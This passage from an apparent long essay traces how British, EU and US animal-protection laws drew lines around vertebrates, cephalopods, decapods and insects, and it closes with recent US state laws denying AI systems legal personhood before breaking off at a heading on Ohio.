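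Why crabs and lobsters disappeared has not been established. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2010), dated 15 June, deals with the Council's version and may explain why. A change in the evidence is unlikely to be the reason, because the Commission had based its proposal on an opinion that put crabs and octopuses in the same category. If Richard Livsey was right about the draft of the 1986 directive, cephalopods may have dropped out of it in the same way.

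The EU adopted Directive 2010/63/EU in September 2010. Its eighth recital, one of the numbered statements of reasons at the start, counts cyclostomes as vertebrates, so lampreys did not need a separate entry. It also gives the reason for including cephalopods, which is that science has shown their "ability to experience pain" and other kinds of harm. The Commission's draft had referred only to a "potential ability", though its list of animals was longer than the final one.

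### The British change of 2013

Britain was still a member of the European Union and had to bring its law into line with EU rules. *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* (2012) extended the 1986 Act to "any living cephalopod" from January 2013 and revoked the 1993 provision on the common octopus, which was now redundant. The licensing system now also covered squid, cuttlefish, nautiluses and the curled octopus.

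The British government could have made this change at any time since 1986 by using its power under the 1986 Act to extend protection to more species. Instead, according to TSO, the official publisher of British legislation, it made the regulations under the European Communities Act 1972, the law for putting European rules into effect. In the first 26 years of the 1986 Act, ministers had used their own power to add only one invertebrate species, and European law required them to add the other 800 or so cephalopods.

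The new protection applied only to scientific research. The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission notes that no EU member state legally required cephalopods to be killed humanely outside research. In the UK, a researcher needed a licence for a procedure that might distress a cuttlefish, but a trawler crew could leave the same species to suffocate on deck.

### Did the Animal Welfare Act 2006 narrow cruelty law?

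While the European institutions were considering EFSA's advice, the UK Parliament replaced the general cruelty law of 1911 with the Animal Welfare Act 2006. The Act, which applies in England and Wales, defines an animal as "a vertebrate other than man". A minister may add invertebrates by regulation, but only if satisfied, on scientific evidence, that animals of that kind can feel pain or suffer.

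*The capacity of Cephalopods and Decapods to experience pain and suffering* records that Advocates for Animals, a Scottish group, had published a report on cephalopods and decapods and called on the government to include both in the new laws for England and Wales and for Scotland. Neither law included them. The Scottish Act of the same year also protects only vertebrates and contains a power to extend that protection, subject to the same condition.

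In its explanatory notes to the 2006 Act, the government justified the definition by saying that vertebrates were then the only demonstrably sentient animals. Yet under a 1993 order, the Home Office had for more than twelve years required a licence for painful experiments on the common octopus because it might feel pain. Another department now left the octopus out of cruelty law because nobody had shown that it did. These positions are consistent only if research law requires less evidence than cruelty law, and no minister seems to have argued that it should.

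Whether the 2006 Act narrowed the law depends on how the courts would have read the 1911 Act. If they had read it to cover captive animals of any kind, a prosecutor could have brought a case about an octopus in an aquarium, which would have failed once the 2006 Act was in force. If they had limited it to vertebrates, the 2006 Act only made that limit explicit.

The wide reading of the 1911 Act is the better one, so the 2006 Act probably narrowed the law on paper. It is much less clear that any invertebrate lost protection in practice, because the cases Bates cites on the old Act's scope all concern vertebrates.

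The new Act improved the protection of vertebrates. It covers animals that are under human control even temporarily, which would have helped the prosecutor of the stag hunters in *Rowley v Murphy*. It also requires people responsible for an animal to meet its needs, so inspectors can act before it suffers.

The more important change for invertebrates was that magistrates, who on the wide reading of the 1911 Act could have settled whether an octopus suffers, can consider the question under the 2006 Act only if a minister has extended the Act to octopuses. The condition about scientific evidence prevents a minister from adding an animal out of sympathy alone, but even a minister who is fully convinced that lobsters feel pain "may" add them and need not.

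The 2006 Act also had a small effect on laboratories. Before it took effect, a scientist who cut open a conscious squid was outside the 1986 Act but might just have been prosecuted for cruelty. From then until January 2013, neither the 1986 Act nor cruelty law applied.

### Eight criteria for pain

The government returned to the question because of a bill it introduced in May 2021, which became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act. The bill dealt with how ministers should take animals into account in making policy, and at first it covered only vertebrates. The environment department, Defra, had meanwhile commissioned a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics to examine the evidence of sentience in cephalopods and decapods. LSE Consulting's *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021) appeared that November and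 drew on more than 300 scientific studies.

Birch's team used eight criteria, rather than a single proof, to assess sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain or pleasure. Four concern the nervous system and how drugs affect it, and four concern behaviour. The team rated its confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, from no confidence to very high confidence, based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence.

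| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The animal has nociceptors | High or very high | High or very high |
| 2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses | High or very high | High or very high |
| 3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions | High or very high | Less than high |
| 4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own equivalents change its response to harm | High or very high | High or very high |
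| 5. It weighs the harm against a possible reward | Medium | Less than high |
| 6. It protects an injured part flexibly, for example by guarding or tending a wound | High or very high | High or very high |
| 7. It learns to avoid harm, beyond simply becoming more or less responsive | High or very high | High or very high |
| 8. It seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | High or very high | Less than high |

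The team then graded the evidence of sentience by how many criteria each group of animals met with high or very high confidence. Seven or more counted as "very strong" evidence, five or six as "strong" and three or four as "substantial". The evidence was very strong for octopuses, strong for true crabs, and substantial for squid, cuttlefish, lobsters, crayfish and hermit crabs. There was less evidence for many prawns and shrimps.

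An experiment published in 2021 by the American biologist Robyn Crook, which the Scottish Commission also cites, shows how a group could meet a criterion. Crook first let each octopus explore a tank with differently patterned chambers and noted which one it preferred. She then injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and kept the animal in its preferred chamber for a while. When the octopus could choose again, it avoided that chamber, while octopuses given harmless salt water did not. This is evidence for the seventh criterion because the animals had connected a place with an injury.

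In the next stage she gave injured octopuses lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and put them in a chamber they had not liked before, which they came to prefer. Uninjured octopuses given lidocaine developed no such preference, so only the injured animals valued the drug, as the eighth criterion requires. The injured octopuses had also bitten at the skin where the acid went in, and they stopped when the lidocaine took effect, which is relevant to the fourth and sixth criteria.

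A sceptic can still say that all of this could happen without feeling, and some of it certainly can. Pflüger's headless frog, which changed feet to wipe off the acid, came close to meeting the sixth criterion. But it would have failed the second and third because it had no brain, and nobody has suggested that a headless frog could learn to prefer the room where its pain stopped. This is why the criteria are more persuasive together than separately. They will not persuade someone who doubts that behaviour is good evidence of feeling in any animal, but that doubt applies equally to dogs.

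The scoring is easier to criticise than the criteria. It gives all eight equal weight, although an octopus choosing an anaesthetic seems to be much stronger evidence of sentience than the presence of nociceptors. The thresholds of three, five and seven are also conventions. The number of criteria a group meets depends heavily on how much researchers have studied it. Crabs might well seek out a painkiller if somebody ran Crook's experiment on them, and a prawn that no one has tested will score badly whatever it feels. The team acknowledged this and treated low confidence as a sign of missing research rather than as evidence that the animal lacked sentience.

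Birch's team therefore recommended including all cephalopods and all decapods, prawns among them. The European Parliament had divided the decapods according to how much was known about each group in 2005, whereas Birch's team applied findings about well-studied species to their relatives. Their approach risks regulating some animals that feel nothing, but Parliament's risks leaving out animals that suffer if nobody has funded the experiments to show it. The British order of 1993 may have made that mistake with the curled octopus. If the rule is that prawns must be killed quickly, regulating animals that feel nothing seems a much less serious mistake than leaving out animals that suffer.

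The report recommended that ministers count cephalopods and decapods as animals under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, and that any new law on sentience cover them. The government adopted the second recommendation.

### What the Sentience Act requires

Within days of the report, the government announced that it would add cephalopods and decapods to its bill. *New paper identifies welfare improvements and research priorities for cephalopods and decapods*, from the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, calls the report "instrumental" in the change. The bill became law in April 2022. It defines an animal as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod mollusc or any decapod crustacean, and it allows the Secretary of State to add other invertebrates by regulation.

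The Act sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on any government policy and say whether ministers are paying "all due regard" to the ways the policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The responsible minister must give Parliament a written response within three months.

The Act requires almost nothing else. A critical committee report on, say, subsidies for crab fishing might embarrass a department, but the minister would not have to change the policy. The Act imposes no duties on fishermen, cooks or scientists, creates no offence of harming an animal, and leaves the definitions in the Acts of 1986 and 2006 unchanged.

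Popular accounts often overstate what the Act says. Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?* quotes the bill as saying that these species "experience feelings in the same way humans do". The Act contains no such statement and does not define sentience. It commits Parliament to treating lobsters as sentient when examining policy, but not to any view of what their experience is like.

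The Sentience Act's modest duties probably help explain why its list was so easy to extend. Adding decapods to the 2006 Act would have exposed people in the seafood trade to prosecution, and adding them to the 1986 Act would have required new laboratory licences, whereas adding them to the Sentience Act created some paperwork for ministers.

### Crabs, lobsters and insects in late 2026

| Law | Cephalopods | Decapods | Insects |
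|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Covered since 2013 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Two current campaigns aim to close gaps shown in this table. Crustacean Compassion's *Join the #PodSquad* asks the government to bring cephalopods and decapods into the Animal Welfare Act in its twentieth year. PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole* asks for decapods to come under the 1986 Act. At present, a scientist in Britain can cut up a conscious lobster without a licence, as in 1876. Both sources are advocacy pages, but their account of which laws apply is accurate.

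The law on boiling may be stricter than the table suggests, because separate regulations govern the killing of animals for food. The Welsh regulations of 2014 prohibit anyone engaged in killing an animal from causing it "any avoidable pain, distress, or suffering". Campaigners thought it unclear whether this covered lobsters, according to Neve's *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*.

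In December 2025, after a legal challenge in 2024, the British government called live boiling "not an acceptable killing method" in its animal welfare strategy for England and promised guidance on which methods comply with the existing rules. The Welsh Government said much the same in a 2026 letter to the Animal Law Foundation, a charity that had written to it with the support of 42 organisations and legal experts. Welsh ministers are working on guidance with Defra and the other devolved governments. The Animal Welfare Committee, which advises these governments, is preparing an opinion on how people treat decapods from capture onwards.

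Press reports have described this as a coming ban. Kaye, in *Supermarkets move to end sale of live lobsters and crabs*, writes that ministers are preparing to introduce one, while Plant Based News says a ban is not guaranteed. The strategy promises guidance, which explains the law but does not change it. If boiling a conscious lobster already breaks the killing regulations, as the government now implies, then cooks all over the country have been breaking them for years without consequence, and guidance may not make much difference.

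Hedges, a member of the Welsh Parliament, argues in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong* that the 2014 regulations already protect lobsters and that a wider review should not delay action on boiling. He reports that a boiled lobster can take more than two minutes to die, while a trained person can split one lengthwise in ten seconds or less. The comparison matters legally because suffering is "avoidable" only if there is a practicable alternative.

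Some retailers and suppliers have gone further than the law requires. Kaye reports that 19 of the 30 assessed by Crustacean Compassion had policies against selling live crustaceans. These policies keep live lobsters away from inexpert home cooks but do not affect restaurants.

Insects have gained no protection in British law, although the evidence about some of them is no longer obviously weaker than the evidence about crabs. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons, Birch and several colleagues applied the same eight criteria to insects and concluded that adult flies and cockroaches met six. Six counts as strong evidence on the 2021 report's scale, and true crabs had met five. The comparison is rough because the 2022 review could draw on newer studies, although Birch worked on both. Still, a government that relied on the score to admit crabs would find it hard to use the score alone to justify excluding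 flies.

Ministers could add insects to the Sentience Act by regulation, and to the Animal Welfare Act if they were satisfied that insects can feel pain, but the 2026 campaigns do not call for either change.

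## Why the boundary lasted

The table compares how long each of the main laws kept its original range of animals, counting to 2026 for laws whose range has not changed.

| Law | Where it drew the line | Years until first change | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York cruelty law, 1867 | Any living creature | Unchanged in substance after 159 | |
| Cruelty to Animals Act 1876 | Vertebrates | 110 | Parliament replaced the Act in 1986, kept the line and gave ministers a power to extend it |
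| Wild Animals in Captivity Protection Act 1900 | Captive birds, beasts, fish and reptiles | 11 | The 1911 Act covered captive animals of any kind |
| Protection of Animals Act 1911 | Domestic and captive animals, arguably including invertebrates | 95 | The Animal Welfare Act 2006 covered only vertebrates |
| US Act of 1966 | Six kinds of mammal | 4 | Congress added other warm-blooded animals |
| US Act as amended in 1970 | Warm-blooded animals | 1 | Officials excluded rats, mice and birds; Congress confirmed most of this in 2002 |
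| Council of Europe convention, 1986 | Vertebrates | Unchanged after 40 | |
| EEC directive, 1986 | Vertebrates | 24 | A new directive added cephalopods |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Vertebrates | 7 | The Home Secretary added the common octopus |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Vertebrates | Unchanged after 20 | |
| EU directive, 2010 | Vertebrates and cephalopods | Unchanged after 16 | |
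| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods | Unchanged after 4 | |

Britain's exclusion of invertebrates stood for 110 years under the 1876 Act mostly because Parliament did not replace the Act. Its long life does not prove that the line was well drawn, since New York's cruelty law, which excludes no animal, has lasted longer. It is harder to explain why the boundary survived when lawmakers wrote new laws. Parliament kept it in 1986, and no invertebrate came under British research law until 1993, 117 years after the vote that fixed the exclusion. In 2006 Parliament adopted the boundary again when it replaced a cruelty law that had arguably never had it.

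### Evidence about pain

If the boundary had followed the best evidence about which animals feel pain, it should have moved when that evidence changed, and at about the same time in laws with the same purpose. Some cases fit this pattern. The Commons kept frogs and fish in the 1876 Act after the Royal Commission had urged caution about them. All the invertebrates now covered by British and EU research law and the 2022 Act were added after scientists had reviewed the evidence.

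In other cases, the boundary did not follow evidence about which animals can feel. Nobody in 1876 offered Parliament evidence that lobsters feel less than frogs. In 2005 the EU's own advisers put crabs and octopuses in the same category, but the 2010 directive covered octopuses and their relatives and left out crabs. In the American dispute over rats and mice, the argument for excluding them was about money and paperwork.

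A comparison of current British laws supports the same conclusion. In February 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee, which the 2022 Act created, sent the Commons environment committee an opinion by two of its own members. That opinion, Meredith and Hawkins (2026), compares ten legal definitions of "animal". The Zoo Licensing Act 1981 covers insects and nearly every other many-celled organism that is not a plant or fungus. The Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 covers certain spiders and scorpions. The Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966, as the profession's regulator interprets it, does not even cover fish.

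Meredith and Hawkins call the differences "unjustifiable on scientific grounds", which is too sweeping for some of the ten. Parliament listed scorpions because they can hurt people, not because of what they feel. But the Acts of 1986 and 2006 are both meant to prevent suffering, and only the 1986 Act covers cuttlefish. Evidence seems to have been necessary to bring an invertebrate under research law, but it has often not been enough.

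### Convenience and numbers

A backbone is easy to check for, which suits a licensing law. The word "captive" in the 1911 Act was much harder to apply, and a Lord Chief Justice had to decide whether it described a cornered stag. But it is also easy to tell that a squid is a cephalopod or a crab a decapod, so ease of use explains why lawmakers chose a zoological group, but not why they chose the vertebrates.

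The number of animals the law would have to cover explains more of why the boundary lasted. It was the main argument against covering American laboratory mice, and in 2009 a committee of the European Parliament used it against covering prawns. The octopus, the first invertebrate Britain protected, created very little work for officials because scientists hardly used it. Understanding Animal Research notes that there were no regulated procedures on octopuses after 1993.

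Still, British law has covered vertebrates that laboratories use in large numbers. Members of Parliament voted to cover frogs in 1876 after hearing that they were used in nine-tenths of experiments, and the 1986 Act covers mice and fish. Officials have treated large numbers as an obstacle only for animals outside the boundary.

The government's handling of decapods since 2022 shows how this works. The Home Office's call for evidence, *Decapods*, acknowledged that there was little information on how scientists and teachers use them. In September 2025 the minister Dan Jarvis said that the Home Office would be guided by the environment department, Defra, which was still "building an evidence base" (Parallel Parliament, *Shellfish*, 2025). In March 2026 a Home Office official set out a plan to the Animals in Science Committee, which advises on the 1986 Act. The plan, as described in Reynolds's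 *Regulation of decapods* (2026), starts with industry-led welfare standards, voluntary reporting and training, followed by further guidance and perhaps technical advice. Only then would ministers consider protecting decapods under the Act.

The letter gives the need for expertise and "sector readiness" as reasons to wait, without disputing that crabs can suffer. These reasons have some merit, since an inspector trained on mice may not know whether a crab is properly anaesthetised, and licensing would do little to protect crabs if nobody could assess the licences. The lack of information is a weaker reason. Nobody knows how many decapods British scientists use because the Act does not require scientists to report them, and voluntary reporting will count only the laboratories that choose to take part.

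### Copying

The laws' wording is good evidence that drafters copied one another. Meredith and Hawkins' table shows that the Acts of 2006 and 2022 define a vertebrate in the same zoological terms as the 1986 Act. James Holt told the Commons in 1877 that he had adapted parts of his abolition bill from the Act he wanted to replace. The EEC directive closely followed the Council of Europe's convention.

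Several lawmakers could have copied the boundary but did not. The 1911 Act used much broader wording. In the 1960s, the US Congress considered bills on "vertebrate animals" but chose a list of six mammals instead. New Zealand began to protect cephalopods and some crustaceans in about 1999, according to Jakopovich, a campaigner who wanted Britain to go much further. He lists Switzerland, Norway and Austria among the places that followed.

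Copying explains how a decision made for one law ended up in others without anyone having to defend it again. It cannot explain why people who had considered the boundary kept it. In 1986 David Mellor knew the case for octopuses and had asked his advisers about it twice, but he refused to extend the law to them.

To make copying help invertebrates, Meredith and Hawkins recommend that other animal laws refer to the definition in the 2022 Act, so that an addition there would extend all of them at once. This would remove the inconsistencies, but it might make additions harder. The 2022 Act was easy to extend because it puts duties only on the government. Under this proposal, cooks, farmers and laboratories would have a reason to oppose each addition.

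### A lack of advocates

For most of the period, hardly anyone with influence asked for invertebrates to be protected. The critics of vivisection accepted their exclusion before the vote of 1876, and Reid's supporters did not contest it in 1883. The reformers of 1914 and 1919 campaigned for dogs. Parliament's priorities have not changed much. In June 2026 a Commons committee considered technical amendments to the rules on animal experiments. Westminster Brief's *Draft Animal (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) includes the transcript, in which an opposition member asks about dogs and monkeys and nobody mentions crabs or lobsters.

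The law changed faster when invertebrates had advocates. By 2021 the campaign group Crustacean Compassion had collected more than 57,000 signatures for a petition on decapods, and the RSPCA and the British Veterinary Association supported it. Ministers changed their bill after the LSE review that November, but the campaign had already raised the issue with them.

Some well-supported proposals failed, however. The European Commission proposed to protect decapods and the elected Parliament voted for crabs and lobsters, but the final directive left them out. American campaigners for mice won a legal settlement and lost it within a month. Public sympathy has not been enough either. Jakopovich quotes a British survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 83% of participants agreed that lobsters can feel pain, 81% that octopuses can and 78% that crabs can. Respondents don't have to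 give anything up to agree with such a statement, which may be why figures like these have had so little effect.

This explanation also risks being circular, because if every defeat counts as proof that the advocates lacked influence, no case could count against it. It is most convincing for the century between Reid's bill of 1883 and Richard Livsey's octopus amendment of 1986, when the record contains few requests of any kind.

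### The charge of bias

None of these explanations requires lawmakers to have been prejudiced against invertebrates, but the philosophers Mikhalevich and Powell argue in *Minds without spines* (2020) that prejudice has played a large part. The journal *Animal Sentience* published the article with more than thirty replies.

They begin with the category itself. Biologists try to group animals by descent, so that a group consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. Vertebrates form such a group, but invertebrates are only what is left over, as Cuvier had complained in 1812 on different grounds. Mikhalevich and Powell then give four reasons why people go on treating the leftovers as one kind of thing:

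- They still picture evolution as a ladder with invertebrates near the bottom. The main American funder of medical research, the NIH, asks applicants why "less highly evolved" animals would not do instead.
- They assume that a very small brain cannot support feeling, although nobody knows how many nerve cells feeling requires.
- They feel little empathy for animals that look and move unlike people, and many find insects and spiders disgusting. Psychologists have found that both reactions make people less likely to believe that a creature has a mind.
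- They worry more about attributing feelings to an animal that has none than about denying feelings to an animal that has them. That may be sensible in a laboratory, but in ethics the second mistake can cause much more suffering.

Mikhalevich and Powell's main argument is that if certain behaviour counts as evidence of feeling in a fish or a rat, it should also count in a bee. One of their examples is an experiment in which researchers trained honeybees to expect sugar with one smell and bitter quinine with another, then shook some of the bees vigorously and offered them mixtures of the two smells. The shaken bees were less willing to try the mixtures, much as an anxious person expects the worst of an ambiguous sign. A sceptic suggested that shaking had merely made the bees better at telling smells apart. Mikhalevich and Powell reply that the shaken bees would then have been keener on mixtures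 close to the sugar smell, and they were not.

Mikhalevich and Powell present the evidence as mixed. They report, for example, that some insects keep feeding and mating after losing parts of their bodies.

The charge of bias is partly right as history. Richard Cross's 1876 phrase "low-class animals" expresses the same idea of a ladder as the NIH's question. The special protection for dogs, cats and horses plainly reflected affection. But affection cannot explain why the Commons insisted on keeping frogs protected, why the common octopus gained protection before the lobster, or why American law protects laboratory hamsters but not laboratory mice. Findings about people's general reactions to insects also cannot show what motivated a particular minister. Bias is probably a better explanation for why so few people questioned the boundary than for how officials answered those who did.

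### The case for the existing line

The neuroscientist Brian Key and the philosopher Deborah Brown gave one of the most forceful replies. Their paper *Minds, morality and midgies* (2020) points out that the human brain does a great deal of complicated work without conscious experience, so flexible behaviour shows that an animal processes information but not that it feels anything. They also object to Mikhalevich and Powell's remark that bumblebees interpret ambiguous signs more optimistically after something pleasant, because "optimism" assumes the feeling that the evidence is supposed to establish.

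Sceptics about insect experience agree that the same standard of evidence should apply to every animal. But they argue that many vertebrates meet it and insects do not, because vertebrates inherited brain structures from ancestors they share with us, and we know those structures produce experience in us. When a dog yelps, we can consider both its behaviour and its brain, but a bee's brain evolved largely separately from ours, so we have only its behaviour to go on.

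Other writers support parts of this position. Cartmill (2020), in *Do beetles have experiences?*, notes that invertebrates lack both language and brains like ours, the two things that make us confident that other people have experiences. Stauffer, a fish biologist, calls it extreme to presume that an animal is sentient merely because nobody has proved otherwise. Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, thinks the evidence makes consciousness in insects and crustaceans much more likely than people usually suppose, but still considers scepticism intellectually respectable. On this view, the vertebrate boundary is a reasonable default until better evidence arrives.

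Powell and Mikhalevich (2020), in *Affective sentience and moral protection*, replied to the critics together. They said they had never claimed to prove that bees feel, only that people should weigh similar evidence similarly. They also questioned the argument from shared brain structures. Scientists once doubted that birds could think in complex ways because birds lack the layered outer brain, or cortex, of mammals, but the birds' behaviour eventually persuaded neurobiologists to reclassify parts of the bird brain by function. Until someone knows which structures produce feeling, nobody can say how close a relative must be before a shared structure counts as evidence.

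Key and Brown have a point, since a similar brain is some evidence of a similar mind, and a cautious person can be more confident about a rat than about a bee. But a law that aims to prevent suffering need not wait until we are equally confident about both. Jones (2017) argues that science cannot settle who should bear the burden of proof. The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The 2021 review also found strong or very strong evidence of sentience in crabs and octopuses, so the default is much weaker for them than for insects.

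### The case for a clear rule

The boundary can also be defended without doubting that invertebrates feel pain, because a narrow rule that people can apply may protect animals better than a wide one they cannot. New York's 1867 law was far wider than the British Act but exempted experiments at medical colleges, so a laboratory frog in London had more practical protection than a laboratory dog in New York.

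The critics Powell and Mikhalevich want officials to consider behaviour, anatomy, ecology and evolutionary history for each group of animals. They admit that this would be more burdensome than a fixed rule, which helps explain why administrators like clear rules.

Birch, who led the 2021 review, has proposed a simpler rule: if there is good evidence of sentience in one species, the law should protect its whole order, such as the decapods. Mikhalevich and Powell object that the same reasoning would let us infer from human speech that lemurs can talk, since both are primates. Birch answers that the rule is practical, because nobody can test every species. His answer is reasonable if the rule is used to decide which animals to protect, and not to infer what each species can do. But the rule can also be too narrow, since evidence of sentience in octopuses would not extend protection to squid,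 which belong to a different order.

Some advocates of wider protection strengthen the case for the vertebrate boundary, probably without meaning to. *Drawing the boundaries of animal sentience* (Veit and Huebner, 2020) argues that if we prefer to err by including too many animals, we have to give up the idea of a clear line between those that feel and those that do not. *Moral treatment for all* (Dietrich and Fox Hall, 2020) holds that nobody can include invertebrates and remain moderate. A legislator who hears that the only options are to protect vertebrates alone or to protect all living things will choose vertebrates alone.

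But there are other places to stop. Powell and Mikhalevich would stop at animals with a centralised nervous system, because they think protecting animals that feel nothing can also be morally harmful, for instance when it prevents useful research. Mallatt and Todd Feinberg stop at vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. The 2022 Act names three groups and is as easy to read as the 1876 Act. The need for a clear rule is therefore a good reason to name groups of animals in the law and not to change the list every year, but it does not favour vertebrates over any other clear list.

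### Whether fish belong inside

Other critics think the boundary protects too many animals. Before he wrote about insects, Key argued in papers of 2015 and 2016 that fish do not feel pain. On this view, human pain depends on the cortex, and because fish have no cortex like ours, a hooked fish that struggles is reacting to injury without feeling it. Lyon Playfair also pointed to the struggling fish in 1876 when he defended excluding cold-blooded animals, though he had no theory of the cortex. If Key is right, the 1876 Act and its successors have imposed licences and inspections to protect animals that cannot suffer.

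The replies follow the same lines as those about bees. Woodruff (2020) concedes that there is no consensus, but points to the complicated and flexible behaviour of fish as evidence that they feel. Culum Brown, a fish biologist, argues that complex cognition evolved more than once and that sentience probably did too, so more than one kind of brain may be able to feel. Powell and Mikhalevich quote another commentator's joke that the same logic would make crickets deaf because they lack ears like ours.

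Birds are a problem for sceptics who argue that fish cannot feel because they lack a cortex like ours, since birds lack one too. If feeling requires such a cortex, parrots would lose legal protection along with trout. If another structure that performs the same function is enough, the lack of a cortex does not exclude fish either, and the question becomes what their brains can do.

Key and Brown seem to accept something like this in their 2020 reply. They say that comparing large brain regions is of limited value for species as distant from us as fish or insects. They propose instead to work out the sequence of operations a brain must perform to have experiences, and then to look for circuits in each species that could carry it out. They note that flies and mammals are already known to share methods for processing what they see. This test does not refer to the backbone, and in principle it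 could admit flies and exclude trout. Sceptics about fish therefore offer little support to anyone defending the vertebrate boundary as it stands.

Fish do have less protection under one British law, the 1966 Act, which the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons interprets as excluding them. People who are not vets can therefore diagnose their illnesses and implant tracking devices in them. Meredith and Hawkins, the British Veterinary Association and the Fish Veterinary Society all want this to change. But no minister seems to have proposed removing fish from the 1986 Act, and the power to extend that Act does not allow it. Fish have kept their protection during a scientific dispute about whether they feel anything, whereas octopuses gained protection only after a review of the evidence.

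### An arbitrary origin and a defensible place

The word "invertebrate" entered the 1876 Act late at night, as a substitute for a word that Forster disliked, and nobody in the debate defended it on its merits. This was an arbitrary way to draw the line, but the line could still be sensible, depending on which animals it puts on each side.

On present evidence, the backbone is a fairly good reason to include an animal but a bad reason to exclude one. Mammals and birds clearly belong under protection, and the case for fish is strong enough to justify caution. Forster's line was much better than the one Cross had proposed, which would have left out every frog and fish. But it also left out octopuses and crabs, for which the evidence is now about as good as for some protected animals, and it may have been wrong to leave out flies. The lawmakers of 1876 could have known that lobsters have nervous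 systems, but not the results of later experiments.

If feeling fades gradually from one kind of animal to the next, as Playfair's "continuous chain" suggested, any legal line will be somewhat arbitrary. It will separate animals that differ very little, as a voting age separates people born a day apart. That excuses a slightly misplaced line, but an octopus is not a borderline case between a vertebrate and a jellyfish. By 1986 Mellor called some cephalopods highly organised and sophisticated, but he kept them out because the boundary already existed and nobody had met his standard for moving it.

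## The first legal lines drawn for AI systems

American legislators have started to bar AI systems from legal personhood before any court has granted it. No government has recognised an AI system as a legal person, except perhaps Saudi Arabia, which announced at a technology conference in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen but never published a document to prove it. By late 2026, four states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, had laws to stop AI from counting as a person.

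A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or the duty to pay damages. Companies and cities are legal persons. American courts have so far refused to recognise any animal as one, although campaigners have asked them to, for example on behalf of an elephant at the Bronx Zoo.

### Four state laws

Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reconstructs the Idaho and Utah debates from hearing recordings. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's bill in 2022, said the farm industry had raised the subject with her because it feared that animal personhood would interfere with its business. She admitted that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for anything nonhuman and called the bill "proactive". Her examples from elsewhere included an orangutan that had arrived in Florida as a legal person and a Texas brothel that planned to give its robots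 workers' rights. Liebman calls such examples apocryphal. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, based its case on the right to own and control "animals, natural resources and technology".

Nichols's first draft, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 647* (2022), denied personhood to "animals". Read literally, that included people, so Nichols added the word "nonhuman" within a week. Playfair had raised a similar problem in 1883, when he said that a ban on experiments on vertebrates would cover a doctor's patients. One senator said of machines, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count," but AI otherwise received little attention.

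North Dakota's first draft in 2023 was broader still. It declared an individual's rights "superior" to those of AI, animals, corporations and governmental entities, and denied personhood to all of them, with an exception for existing companies and public bodies. Legislators cut this down to a definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. Liebman does not count the result as a true ban on personhood.

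Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) has the longest list, denying legal personhood to eleven categories that include AI, land, weather, plants and astronomical objects. Walt Brooks, the sponsor, said he laughed when a constituent suggested the bill, because he thought it silly to have to define a person, but that he then read about environmentalists using personhood as a "weapon". He spoke about a river, the Bronx Zoo elephant and dairy cows, while opponents spoke mostly about the Great Salt Lake. AI comes first on the list but hardly figures in Liebman's account of the debates. Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence* also treats AI as a secondary effect of a bill about nature.

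The Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues on behalf of animals, challenged the Utah law in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) called the law vague and unconstitutional. The trial court dismissed the case that May because it did not think it could decide the dispute.

Tennessee's law of April 2026 is the only one of the four that deals with machines alone. Its sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives, chatbots that candidates had tried to put on ballots, and deaths linked to AI companions, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The bill originally defined "human being" to include the unborn from fertilisation, but the Senate removed that definition, along with one of "life", and kept only the exclusion of machines from the word "person", according to Legilist's *SB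 837*.

The table adds Ohio's bill, which goes further than any of the four laws.

| State | Operative words | Animals excluded too? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Yes | Law |
| North Dakota, 2023 | "Person" does "not include" AI | Yes | Law |
| Utah, 2024 | Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Yes | Law |
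| Tennessee, 2026 | "Person" does not include AI or "any type of machine" | No | Law |
| Ohio, House Bill 469 | AI systems "are declared to be nonsentient entities for all purposes" | No | In a House committee in August |

Other states have tried but not yet succeeded. Oklahoma's House passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and a Senate committee approved it in April. The bill seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to reintroduce new versions of some of his AI proposals. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri repeated Utah's eleven categories and its definitions word for word, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

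### Ohio's declaration about sentience

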